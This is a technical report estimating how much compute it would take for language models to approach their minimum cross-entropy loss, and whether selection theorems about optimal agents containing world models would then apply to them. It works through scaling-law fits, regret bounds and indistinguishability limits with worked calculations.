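# The compute, energy and money needed to bring neural networks close to their minimum loss

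## What is reducible loss, and why would it matter if a network brought it close to zero?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. During training, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a passage. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to give a higher probability to the token that did come next. This lowers the *loss*, the model's average surprise per token. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. A writer may, for example, have three reasonable choices for the next word. The *reducible loss*, also called "the gap", is the part of the loss above this minimum, which a better model could remove.

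Researchers have proved theorems about systems that predict or act as well as possible, for instance that such a system must contain a model of its world. Trained networks don't perform that well, so whether the theorems are relevant to them depends in part on how close the networks can get to optimal. Getting closer takes computation, electricity and money.

### Surprise, measured in nats

If a model gave probability q to the token that came next, the surprise of that token is −ln q. The surprise is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 1/2, and 4.6 for 1/100. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. The *cross-entropy loss* is the average surprise over a large amount of text, in nats per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses it as the main measure of how well a model does.

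Before modern neural networks existed, Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated how unpredictable English is by having people guess what came next in English text. Developers now train large language models on essentially the same guessing task, as Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) point out in *Large language models and the entropy of English*.

A biased coin shows where the floor comes from. Say it lands heads 70% of the time, and the "text" is a record of its tosses. The best possible predictor gives heads 70% and tails 30% every time, and its average surprise is 0.7 × ln(1/0.7) + 0.3 × ln(1/0.3) = 0.611 nats. That number is the *entropy* of the coin, and neither more data nor a bigger model lowers it. A model that gives heads any other probability pays extra (own calculations):

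| Model's probability for heads | Loss (nats) | Gap above the entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69315 | 0.08228 |
| 63.3% | 0.62082 | 0.00995 |
| 67.9% | 0.61189 | 0.00102 |
| 69.7% | 0.61089 | 0.00002 |
| 70% | 0.61086 | 0 |

The extra loss is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the true probabilities p and the model's probabilities q, which is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the possible outcomes. For the 50% model it is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.236 − 0.153, or about 0.082 nats. Near the minimum, the extra loss shrinks with the square of the model's error. A model that is 6.7 percentage points off has an extra loss of about 0.01 nats, and one that is 0.3 points off has 500 times less. The rest of this report uses extra losses of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.00002 nats as targets. For this coin, they correspond to a fairly rough model, a good one and a nearly exact one.

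In real text every context has its own odds, so both quantities become averages over contexts. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, write the split as

loss = average entropy of the next token + average divergence of the model from the true odds.

This identity is exact. The divergence term reaches zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones in every context in the text.

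The entropy term depends on how much information the predictor has. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict loss curves from properties of the text alone, and defines a separate minimum loss for each context length. The minimum falls as the context grows, and a model reaches it only with unlimited data and enough capacity. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) attributes the minimum to information that is relevant to the output but missing from the input. Adding a missing document to the prompt therefore lowers the minimum without changing the model. So "the entropy of text" means the entropy of a particular body of text given a particular amount of context.

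### Compute, and the shape of the curve

Researchers measure training compute in *FLOP* (floating-point operations), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that training a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, with 2 used to compute the prediction and roughly twice that to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP. By this estimate, training Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens took 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP (own calculation). Numbers this large are compared in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten, so going from 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP is an increase of three orders of magnitude.

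A given budget can pay for a big model and little text, or a small model and a lot of it. The split that gives the lowest loss is *compute-optimal*. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for it by training over 400 models and fitting a formula to their final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the minimum loss, the middle term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the last term is the loss added by a finite amount of training. Their analysis favours increasing N and D in about equal proportion, and they trained Chinchilla to test this. Using the same amount of compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, Chinchilla did clearly better on a wide range of evaluations.

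If N and D follow the best split, both penalties shrink as the same power of total compute C, and the formula collapses to a single curve:

L(C) = E + a·C^(−k), with k = αβ/(α + β)

This is a *power law with a floor*, and k is the *compute exponent*. Subtracting E and taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log a − k·log C, which is a straight line with slope −k on log-log axes. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore divides the gap, L − E, by the same number, 10^k, however small the gap already is. More compute always shrinks the gap, but no finite amount brings it to zero. Cutting the gap tenfold takes 10^(1/k) times the compute, which is 100 times if k is 0.5 and 10,000 times if k is 0.25. The fitted exponents for language are lower than both.

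On a log-log plot, the gap between the loss and its floor E follows a straight line, while the raw loss bends as it nears E. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a pure power law with no floor, though they remarked that the loss would have to flatten out eventually. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) then added the floor as a constant for images, video and mathematics, and called the two parts of the loss irreducible and reducible. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) refitted six models of the open Pythia family and found that leaving out the floor cut the exponent almost in half. Halving the exponent squares the estimated factor by which compute must grow to shrink the gap by a given proportion, so a tenfold increase would become a hundredfold one.

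Here, "compute-optimal" means reaching the lowest loss for a fixed *training* budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers train small models on far more text than this optimum to get models that are cheap to run. These models have a higher loss than the compute-optimal curve, which shows the best case for a given training budget.

### The floor is a fitted number

Hoffmann and colleagues write that E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text", but this is their interpretation of the term, and they did not measure it. Henighan and colleagues explain that the interpretation holds only if a transformer could match the true distribution exactly, given first unlimited data and then unlimited size and compute. They also thought that even the largest language models of 2020 did not yet allow a meaningful estimate of the entropy of language.

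Scheibner and colleagues ran four models on web text and found that the loss per character was still falling at contexts of about 10,000 characters, though it did seem to level off for poetry. They do not rule out that the loss would keep falling toward zero as contexts grow, which would make the entropy per character zero. Barkeshli and colleagues object that the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition, because there is no true generating process whose entropy could be measured. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that a high loss on a word may be reducible, because the model is bad, or irreducible, because the writer had many good options, and that the corpus alone is not enough to tell which.

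Fitting the curve adds further uncertainty. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for every curve that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When these curves were extrapolated to 300 times the largest run, their estimates of the compute needed for the same loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. The best fit can also include a floor where theory predicts none. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds its own input, and a large enough one can do so perfectly, so its irreducible loss ought to be zero. But in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the curve fitted substantially worse without a floor. The paper's explanation is that part of the input has so little structure that the network learns it extremely slowly, which looks just like a floor over any practical range.

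Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a floor of 0.317 nats per byte of recent web text and treat anything from 0.260 to 0.334 as plausible. The upper end is the loss that the best open model had already reached. English tokens are about 4.5 characters long, so the range is 0.074 × 4.5 ≈ 0.33 nats per token wide (own calculation), about thirty times the largest of the three target gaps. The fitted curve therefore could not show whether a network had come within 0.01 nats of the true floor.

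The fitted floor, E, is still the best available estimate of the true entropy. The true entropy could be lower than E, which would make every real gap larger than the computed one and put the targets further away, or higher, which would bring them nearer. The baseline curve for the calculations comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), in which Besiroglu and colleagues partially reconstructed the original data and refit Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.

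### From low loss to structure

A *selection theorem* shows that any system that does well enough at a task must have a certain structure. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, explains the idea in terms of selection pressure. If an environment favours agents that score well, the theorem shows what the best-scoring agents look like. The pressure could come from natural selection, the market or the training of a neural network. A well-known family, the coherence theorems, shows that an agent behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility when no alternative strictly beats its choices. Other selection theorems show that a good enough agent must contain a model of its environment. Agents are usually judged by their *regret*, the gap between their success and the best achievable.

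Applied to neural networks, the argument runs like this:

1. Training selects networks for low loss.
2. Selection theorems describe systems with minimal loss or minimal regret.
3. So a network close enough to the minimum should have the structure that the theorems describe.

A gap of exactly zero would mean that the model's probabilities match the true ones for any text that could occur. This is a fact only about the model's outputs, but the theorem connects it to what is inside the network. If the argument works, we could learn something about the insides of a network too complicated to inspect, just from knowing how well it predicts.

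A network may never bring its reducible loss close to zero. In principle, the power law allows any gap, however small, given enough resources, but the way developers spend their budgets works against small gaps. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best use of a fixed budget is to train a very large model and stop well before convergence, the point where further training no longer helps. The curve may also underestimate the loss of large models. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) splits the loss into three components and finds, across 32 models spanning five orders of magnitude in size, that only one follows a power law while the other two barely change. That component makes up most of the loss in small models but a smaller share in large ones, which would explain reports that the loss of very large models falls more slowly than the curves predict.

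It can also fail because the average loss can be close to its minimum while a few predictions are badly wrong. An average gap of 0.001 nats could come from small errors on every token, or from perfect prediction on 999 tokens out of 1,000 and a probability of only 37% for a certain outcome on the remaining one (own calculation: ln(1/0.37) ≈ 1 nat, spread over 1,000 tokens). At 0.00002 nats, the same error could still occur once in every 50,000 tokens. The structure a theorem describes might matter only on those rare tokens.

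There is some evidence that this happens in practice. When Scheibner and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model, its loss at short contexts soon settled near its final value, while its loss at long contexts kept improving slowly. The ability to keep track of a document over thousands of characters, which sounds much like having a model of what the document is about, accounted for a small part of the average loss and came late. Henighan and colleagues trained image-predicting networks further to classify photographs, and classification kept improving with network size even where the image-prediction loss had nearly reached its minimum. They concluded that significant information about what a picture shows may lie in the "last few bits" of the loss. That makes the last reduction in loss worth paying for, and it also means that a network whose loss is near its minimum can still have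 a good deal to learn.

There is a further mismatch for agents, because a bound on regret concerns how well an agent does the tasks someone might give it, while the loss on web text weights each task by how often it appears there. Some of those tasks almost never appear.

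## How close to the minimum must a system be before optimality theorems apply to it?

Some selection theorems hold only for exactly optimal systems. If the loss follows a power law, a network trained with finite compute never reaches its minimum loss, so those theorems don't apply to any real network. Other theorems also cover imperfect systems. They limit how inaccurate a system's model of the world can be, given how well the system does its tasks, and one of them gives a useful limit even for an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one.

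Optimality theorems are about performance on tasks, so how close a system's loss must be to the minimum depends on how tightly the gap between them, in nats, limits the mistakes the system can make on a task.

### Theorems about exact optima

The *good regulator theorem* is the best-known early result of this kind. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, proved it for regulators, meaning anything that acts to keep a system's outcomes steady. Their examples include an airport control tower and the part of a cow's brain that keeps its blood temperature constant. The outcome depends on the state of the system and on the regulator's action. A regulator is optimal if its outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, the same measure of unpredictability as for the coin in the previous section. The proof has four steps:

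1. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes.
2. Moving a little probability from one action to the other can make the outcome probabilities more unequal, which lowers the entropy.
3. An optimal regulator has no room for improvement, so all the actions it takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome.
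4. We can therefore keep one action for each state and drop the rest at no cost. What remains is a regulator whose action is a function of the system's state.

Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system. They add that other optimal regulators need not be models but are unnecessarily complex. So the theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators.

Such a function is a "model" only in a loose sense, because it may be constant. If one action gives a good outcome in every state, the simplest optimal regulator always takes that action and contains no information about the system. The online essay *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* notes that people still dispute whether the 1970 paper shows what its title claims.

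The proof also fails for a regulator that is only nearly optimal, because step 3 requires that no improvement be possible. Suppose a valve sticks in one hour out of 1,000, and a regulator that checks the valve can always correct for it. A regulator that never checks gets the usual outcome except in the hour when the valve sticks. Its outcome entropy is 0.001 × ln(1,000) + 0.999 × ln(1/0.999) ≈ 0.008 nats, against 0 for the regulator that checks (own calculation). It is within 0.01 nats of the optimum, even though its behaviour carries no information about the valve.

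*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (John Wentworth, 2021) added conditions that force a regulator to build a real model. The regulator first sees evidence about the system and stores what it needs in a memory. It learns which goal to pursue only later, when it has just the memory to rely on. For example, you might look at the sky in the morning and write yourself a note, then be offered a bet on rain in the afternoon at odds you couldn't have known in advance. To bet as well as possible at any odds, you need a note with the probability of rain on it. In general, if the possible goals are varied enough, the smallest memory that allows optimal choices on all of them holds the probability of each state of the system, given the evidence. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this family of theorems to systems in which the outcome is partly random even once the state and the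 action are fixed.

Wentworth's version assumes an exact optimum, the smallest possible memory and sufficiently varied goals. Its conclusion no longer follows if the optimum is only approximate. Suppose the note reads "70%" both on days when the true probability is 70% and on days when it is 69.7%. This loses you money only if the odds fall between those two numbers, and then at most 0.3 cents on a one-dollar bet. A regulator can therefore be nearly optimal without distinguishing the two, and the theorem gives no estimate of how much imprecision is possible for a given loss in performance.

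In *Selection Theorems*, also from 2021, Wentworth proposed a research programme to collect results of this kind and use them to work out what data structures represent goals and world models in an agent. The coherence theorems, one of the programme's starting points, have the same limitation. An agent that passes up a strictly better option once in 1,000 choices doesn't meet their condition, so the theorems don't show that it is 99.9% of the way to maximizing expected utility.

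### Agents that adapt to changes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem whose conclusion weakens gradually as the agent gets worse. The environment is a set of variables that influence one another, such as diseases, treatments and symptoms. A *causal model* of the environment is a graph of which variables influence which, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent sees some of the variables and makes one decision, which earns a utility. Then something changes the environment, and the agent has to decide well without retraining. For example, a doctor might move to a ward where the patients have all received a new treatment.

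The theorem assumes that:

- each variable has finitely many values, and the set of variables includes all common causes;
- the decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility, which allows for forecasting and classification but excludes most control problems;
- the best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment;
- the agent's regret is at most δ after every *local intervention*, a change that fixes or shifts the value of a variable, and after every random mixture of such changes.

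If δ is 0, then for almost all environments the agent's decisions determine the exact causal model of everything that influences the utility. (The exceptions are finely tuned cases, for instance a variable that changes the spread of the utility but not its average.) If δ is above 0, they determine an approximate model, whose probabilities P′ differ from the true ones by at most

|P′(v | causes of v) − P(v | causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ),

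where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The constant of proportionality depends on the environment, so the theorem has no universal number in it.

The coin from the previous section, which lands heads 70% of the time, gives a one-variable example. A referee tosses it with probability q and otherwise places it tails up. The agent is told q, guesses heads or tails, and earns 1 if it is right. Guessing heads wins with probability 0.7q and guessing tails with probability 1 − 0.7q, so the best agent switches from tails to heads at q = 1/1.4 ≈ 0.714. An observer who sees the agent switch there can calculate the coin's bias as 1/(2 × 0.714) = 0.70. With a regret of up to 0.01, the agent may switch anywhere between q = 0.707 and q = 0.721, so the observer's estimate lies between 0.693 and 0.707. With ten times that regret, up to 0.1, the estimate lies between 0.636 and 0.778,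 so the error is also roughly ten times as large (own calculations).

When regret is above zero, the recovered graph may also lack a link where one variable affects another only weakly, because the effect can fall within the error bounds. Under the same assumptions, Richens and Everitt proved the converse of their theorem, that an approximate causal model with small errors is enough to find decisions whose regret is proportional to those errors.

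A language model that predicts text fits the second assumption fairly well, because its prediction usually doesn't change what the writer wrote. The last assumption is much harder to meet, because it concerns decisions after every possible change to the process behind the data. A low loss on ordinary web text doesn't show that a model would decide well after such changes.

### Agents that pursue goals over many steps

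Most agents do affect their environment, and *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about them. In the theorem, the environment has a finite number of states, and each action the agent takes moves it to a new state with some fixed probability. A world model is an estimate of these *transition probabilities*. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. The number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*.

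The agent can see the full state, the environment allows it to get from any state to any other, and there are at least two actions. The agent doesn't choose at random. For every goal of depth up to n, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Then its behaviour determines every transition probability P to within

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof uses an agent's choices to estimate a probability. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with an unknown probability P. The agent succeeds if it starts with action a and the door then opens at most k times in 50 pulls, or if it starts with action b and the door then opens more than k times. Its first action shows which outcome it is betting on. A good agent starts with b when k is small and with a when k is large. It switches near the median number of openings, which is close to 50P, so the value of k at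 the switch gives an estimate of P. An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong k, but the error is limited because, far from the median, one action is much more likely to succeed than the other.

Fifty pulls correspond to a depth of 101. If P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds half as often as the best agent, the bound is √(2 × 0.25 / (100 × 0.5)) = 0.1. An agent that succeeds only 1% as often as the best agent has the same bound if it maintains that rate on goals of depth 5,001, since √(0.5 / (5,000 × 0.01)) = 0.1 (own calculations). So the regret can be far from zero if the agent reaches the required fraction of the best possible success rate on every goal and some of the goals are long.

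The bound is loose for rare events. If P is 0.001, δ = 0.5 and n = 101, it is √(0.002 / 50) ≈ 0.006, six times the probability itself (own calculation). The agent might treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. Richens and colleagues note that there can be low-probability transitions that an imperfect agent does not have to learn.

An agent provably needs no world model for *myopic* goals, which it must reach immediately after its first action. Even if the agent is optimal for all such goals, the best error bound that anyone can derive for transition probabilities estimated from its behaviour is 1, which every estimate satisfies. To pick the best action, the agent only needs to rank its options correctly, so it makes the same choice whether two actions work 90% and 20% of the time or 51% and 50%. The actual probabilities start to matter when the agent must weigh up longer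 plans.

Language models aren't myopic in this sense, even though they predict one token at a time, because their loss depends on the probability they give to the next token, and ranking the options correctly isn't enough to minimize it. A predictor with a gap of zero therefore has the exact probabilities. These describe how text continues, and they include the effects of actions only where the text reports an action and its result.

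The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. It also requires the agent to see the full state of its environment, which hardly any real agent does.

### When the agent only does well on average

δ must hold for every goal, so if an agent fails completely at a single goal, δ is 1 and the bound becomes infinite. This happened in Richens and colleagues' experiment, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. However long the agents trained, they always failed completely at some goals. Yet the world models extracted from them had low average error, which fell in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. Low average regret seemed to be enough to recover an accurate world model.

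Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved a version of this. It allows the agent to choose at random, and assumes only that its regret averages at most δ̄ over the either-or goals from the proof above. Then the average error in the transition probabilities is at most

t/√n + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/n, with t = √((1 + 2m)/(1 − 2m)) and c = 4m/(1 + 2m).

Here n is the number of attempts, and m, which can be any number between 0 and 0.5, separates nearly even bets from clear ones. With m = 0.25, 1,000 attempts and an average regret of 0.02, the first two terms are 1.73/31.6 ≈ 0.055 and 0.02/0.667 = 0.03, or 0.085 in total (own calculation).

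Making goals longer no longer compensates for high regret in this bound, because the second term doesn't depend on n. Since c is below 1, the bound can't be lower than the average regret. An agent with an average regret of 0.5 might succeed fully on half of the goals and fail completely on the rest, and nothing then follows about the part of the environment where it fails. A theorem about average regret therefore needs a regret of a few percent, while a theorem about regret on every goal can still apply at 50%.

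Nayebi also dealt with agents that see only part of the state, a case that Richens and colleagues had left open. The agent bets on whether some event will follow a given sequence of actions. Suppose that two histories lead to the same current observation, but the right bet is a confident "yes" after one and a confident "no" after the other. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them must incur regret on at least one. Its average regret is then at least q × c/2, where q is the share of the evaluation in which this confusion matters. If q is 1 in 1,000 and m is 0.25, then c is 0.667 and the minimum average regret is 0.001 × 0.667/2 ≈ 0.0003 (own calculation). An agent with an average regret of 0.001 might therefore lack this memory. To prove that an agent must have it, we'd need to know that its average regret is below 0.0003, and this threshold gets lower as q gets smaller.

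The kind of test also matters, because a bet at even odds shows only which side of 50% a probability is on. Nayebi gives an example in which even a perfect bettor's choices at these odds don't determine the probabilities. Bets at K evenly spaced odds determine them with a mean squared error of at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is the average regret. For 10 different odds and an average regret of 0.01, this bound is 0.0225, which corresponds to a typical error of up to 0.15 (own calculation). However low the regret, the transition probabilities don't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion.

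Nayebi lists three other extensions from 2026, by Khetarpal and colleagues, Harwood and colleagues, and Cifuentes, all of which require the environment or the goals to be fully observed.

### How many tokens it takes to notice a gap

To apply these results to a language model, we need to know what a gap of, say, 0.001 nats per token means in practice. One way to judge this is by how much text someone would have to read to notice the gap.

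Suppose a judge with unlimited ability must decide whether a person or a model wrote a text, and can compute both the true probability of each token and the model's. Each token then provides evidence equal to the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's. If a person wrote the text, this evidence averages exactly the gap between the model's loss and the minimum. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the evidence adds up, and a text of T tokens provides T times the gap on average. Each nat of evidence changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

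In the coin example, a model that gives heads a probability of 63.3% rather than 70% has a gap of about 0.01 nats per toss, so the judge collects one nat in about 100 tosses. If the model gives 69.7%, the judge needs about 50,000 tosses.

*Pinsker's inequality*, a standard result in information theory, turns this into a limit on what any judge can do. The *total variation distance* between two sources is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event, such as "the text contains a spelling mistake". If D is the total divergence in nats, then

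total variation distance ≤ √(D/2).

If a text is equally likely to come from a person or the model, a judge can identify the source with probability at most (1 + distance)/2. For a text of 1,000 tokens and a gap of 0.00002 nats per token, D = 0.02, so the distance is at most √0.01 = 0.1. No judge can then be right more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The distance is the same in both directions, so this limit also applies to text the model writes, even though the loss measures only how well the model predicts text by people.

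For the same 1,000 tokens, a gap of 0.001 gives a distance of at most √0.5 ≈ 0.71, so a judge could be right up to 85% of the time. A gap of 0.01 gives a bound of √5 ≈ 2.2, which sets no limit because the distance can't exceed 1. Pinsker's inequality gives only an upper bound, so the true figures would be a little lower. If the evidence comes in many small pieces, the judge would be right about 54%, 76% and 99% of the time for gaps of 0.00002, 0.001 and 0.01 (own calculation, treating the total evidence as normally distributed).

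Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, used the same idea to forecast AI, in a method that their research group, Epoch AI, calls the Direct Approach. Their judge starts at even odds and keeps reading until they reach a chosen level of confidence. On average, this takes about

(2s − 1) × ln(s/(1 − s)) / gap

tokens for a confidence of s, which is their formula in the case where both kinds of mistake are equally likely. The top of the fraction is 0.8 × ln 9 ≈ 1.76 nats for 90% confidence and 0.98 × ln 99 ≈ 4.50 nats for 99%. For the three target gaps, this gives (own calculations):

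| Gap (nats per token) | Tokens for one nat of evidence | Tokens for 90% confidence | Tokens for 99% confidence | Largest possible distance over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 176 | 450 | no limit |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,760 | 4,500 | 0.71 |
| 0.00002 | 50,000 | 87,900 | 225,000 | 0.1 |

At a gap of 0.01, a perfect judge needs about a paragraph. At 0.00002, they need a book.

Barnett and Besiroglu argue that if experts can't tell a model's long outputs from those of skilled people, the model must be at least as competent as those people. This condition is meant to be sufficient but not necessary, as *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) also points out. For example, a program can play Go superbly in a style that no human would mistake for a person's. The method therefore gives a gap small enough for a model to be as useful as a person,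 but a much larger gap may also be enough.

Human judges also learn less from each piece of evidence than perfect judges would. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that this "slowdown" is a constant factor, which they put very roughly between 10 and 290. They guess that a model would have to go undetected for between 3,100 and 142,000 tokens to transform the economy. At 90% confidence, the logarithmic midpoints of these ranges, about 53 and 21,000 tokens, correspond to a gap of 1.76 × 53 / 21,000 ≈ 0.004 nats per token (own calculation), which is between the 0.01 and 0.001 targets. The ends of the ranges give gaps from 0.0001 to 0.16, so the requirement is very imprecise.

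All of these numbers depend on the assumption that the fitted floor is the true entropy. A commenter on Barnett's post about the method, *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, disputed this. If the floor is 0.05 nats per token too high, then even a model that reached it would produce text that gives evidence that a model wrote it, at a rate of one nat every 20 tokens.

### Average loss and rare tasks

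The theorems of Richens and Everitt require low regret for every change to the environment, and those of Richens and colleagues require it for every goal. But a system with a low average loss can still make large errors in rare contexts, and the rarer the context, the larger the errors can be.

Suppose that a certain kind of context makes up a fraction f of all tokens. Since the divergence is never negative, its average within such contexts is at most the gap divided by f. By Pinsker's inequality, the model's probabilities for the next token can then be off by as much as √(gap/(2f)) on average. So if we want a guarantee that they are off by at most e, we need

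gap ≤ 2 × f × e².

Suppose we want the probabilities to be right to within 0.1. A gap of 0.01 guarantees this only for contexts that make up at least half of the tokens, since 0.01 / (2 × 0.01) = 0.5. With a gap of 0.001, the threshold falls to one token in 20, and with a gap of 0.00002, to one in 1,000 (own calculations). A model could well do better than this, but we can't rule out from the loss alone that much of the remaining gap comes from the contexts the theorem is about.

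A guarantee of this kind is enough for the theorem about goals, if we can get it. An agent that acts on predictions accurate to within 0.1 will pick the wrong side of an either-or goal only when the true probability is between 0.4 and 0.6. In the worst case it succeeds 40% of the time when it could have succeeded 60% of the time, a failure rate δ of one third. For goals of depth 101, the theorem then limits the error in a transition probability of 0.5 to √(0.5 / (100 × 0.667)) ≈ 0.09 (own calculation).

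The large number of goals makes the required gap very small. Nayebi counts on the order of n × A × S² goals for an environment with S states, A actions and n attempts per goal. For the small environment in the experiment, that is 50 × 5 × 20² = 100,000 goals. If a text consisted only of questions about these goals, all equally common and each with a one-token answer, each question would make up one token in 100,000. To guarantee that every answer is right to within 0.1, the loss would have to be within 2 × 0.00001 × 0.01 = 0.0000002 nats of its minimum (own calculation). That is a hundred times smaller than the strictest of the three targets, even though the environment has only 20 states.

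A theorem that requires only low average regret allows a much larger gap. For the same imaginary text, a gap of 0.001 limits the average error in the answers to √0.0005 ≈ 0.022, and the average regret to about 4 × 0.022 ≈ 0.09. A gap of 0.00002 limits the average regret to 4 × 0.0032 ≈ 0.013, which is in the range where Nayebi's bound is informative (own calculations). But if such questions make up only 1% of the text, the error limit is ten times higher, and the average regret at a gap of 0.00002 could be around 0.12. An average-case theorem can still apply when some goals in its set are rare, but the set as a whole must be a fair share of what the model trained on.

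None of the three targets comes from a selection theorem. The target of 0.00002 nats follows from Pinsker's inequality and our choice to let a judge be right at most 55% of the time about a text of 1,000 tokens (2 × 0.1² / 1,000 = 0.00002). The targets of 0.01 and 0.001 nats are conventional round numbers, at which a perfect judge collects one nat of evidence in 100 and 1,000 tokens respectively.

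## How much more compute does each cut in the gap take?

Halving the gap takes about 49 times as much compute, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 400,000 times as much. These figures, and those below, come from the fitted loss formula, assuming the best split of compute between model size and training text. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about the largest that forecasters think feasible by 2030, would end with a gap of 0.016 nats per token. Reaching 0.01 nats would take 15 times as much compute as that run, 0.001 nats about 6 million times, and 0.00002 nats about 20 quadrillion times (own calculations).

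### The best split of a budget

The formula for the loss is L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, and training costs C = 6ND FLOP. If C stays the same, so does the product of N and D, and a model with 1% more parameters can train on only about 1% fewer tokens. The extra parameters lower the term A/N^α by about α percent (0.35% in the replicated fit). The missing tokens raise the term B/D^β by about β percent. If the saving is larger than the cost, a bigger model is better, and if it's smaller, more text is better. The loss is lowest where the two cancel:

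α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives

N = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)),

and D then grows as C^(α/(α+β)). Czech, Xu and colleagues use the same pair of exponents in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026).

The term A/N^α shrinks as N^(−α). Since N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), the term shrinks as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The term B/D^β shrinks as D^(−β), which gives the same power of C. So the whole gap follows one power law:

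gap = a × C^(−k), where k = αβ/(α + β) and a = A × (1 + α/β) × (αA/βB)^(−α/(α+β)) × 6^k

For the replicated fit, k = (0.3478 × 0.3658) / (0.3478 + 0.3658) = 0.1272/0.7136 ≈ 0.178, and a = 940.3 × 2.093 × 1.376 ≈ 2,709 (own calculations). Making the gap f times smaller takes f^(1/k) = f^5.609 times as much compute. Halving the gap therefore takes about 49 times as much compute, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 406,000 times as much.

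We can check the formula against Chinchilla, which used about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. For that budget, the formula gives a best split of 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens (own calculation). The real model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

A poor split between parameters and tokens wastes little compute and matters far less than the exponent k. Czech and colleagues studied the scaling experiments behind Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta that took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A popular shortcut for finding the best split, which fits a parabola to the losses at each budget, overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60%, and this error wasted 6.5% of the compute. Under the replicated fit, even ten times the best ratio of tokens to parameters takes only about 60% more compute to reach the same loss (own calculation).

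### Two fits to one set of experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues published one set of values for E, A, α, B and β in 2022, and *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication, produced another from the same experiments. This table gives both sets and what they imply, assuming that developers always choose the best split and have enough text to train on. The rows from k downward were calculated for this report. The largest known training runs of 2025 used around 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

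| | Replicated fit (2024) | Original fit (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.8172 | 1.6934 |
| A and α | 482.01 and 0.3478 | 406.4 and 0.3392 |
| B and β | 2,085.43 and 0.3658 | 410.7 and 0.2849 |
| Compute exponent, k | 0.178 | 0.155 |
| Compute to halve the gap | 49 times | 88 times |
| Compute to cut the gap tenfold | 406,000 times | 2.9 million times |
| Gap at 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.047 nats | 0.079 nats |
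| Gap at 2 × 10^29 FLOP | 0.016 nats | 0.031 nats |
| Compute for a gap of 0.01 | 3.0 × 10^30 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^32 FLOP |
| Compute for a gap of 0.001 | 1.2 × 10^36 FLOP | 8.9 × 10^38 FLOP |
| Compute for a gap of 0.00002 | 4.1 × 10^45 FLOP | 8.4 × 10^49 FLOP |

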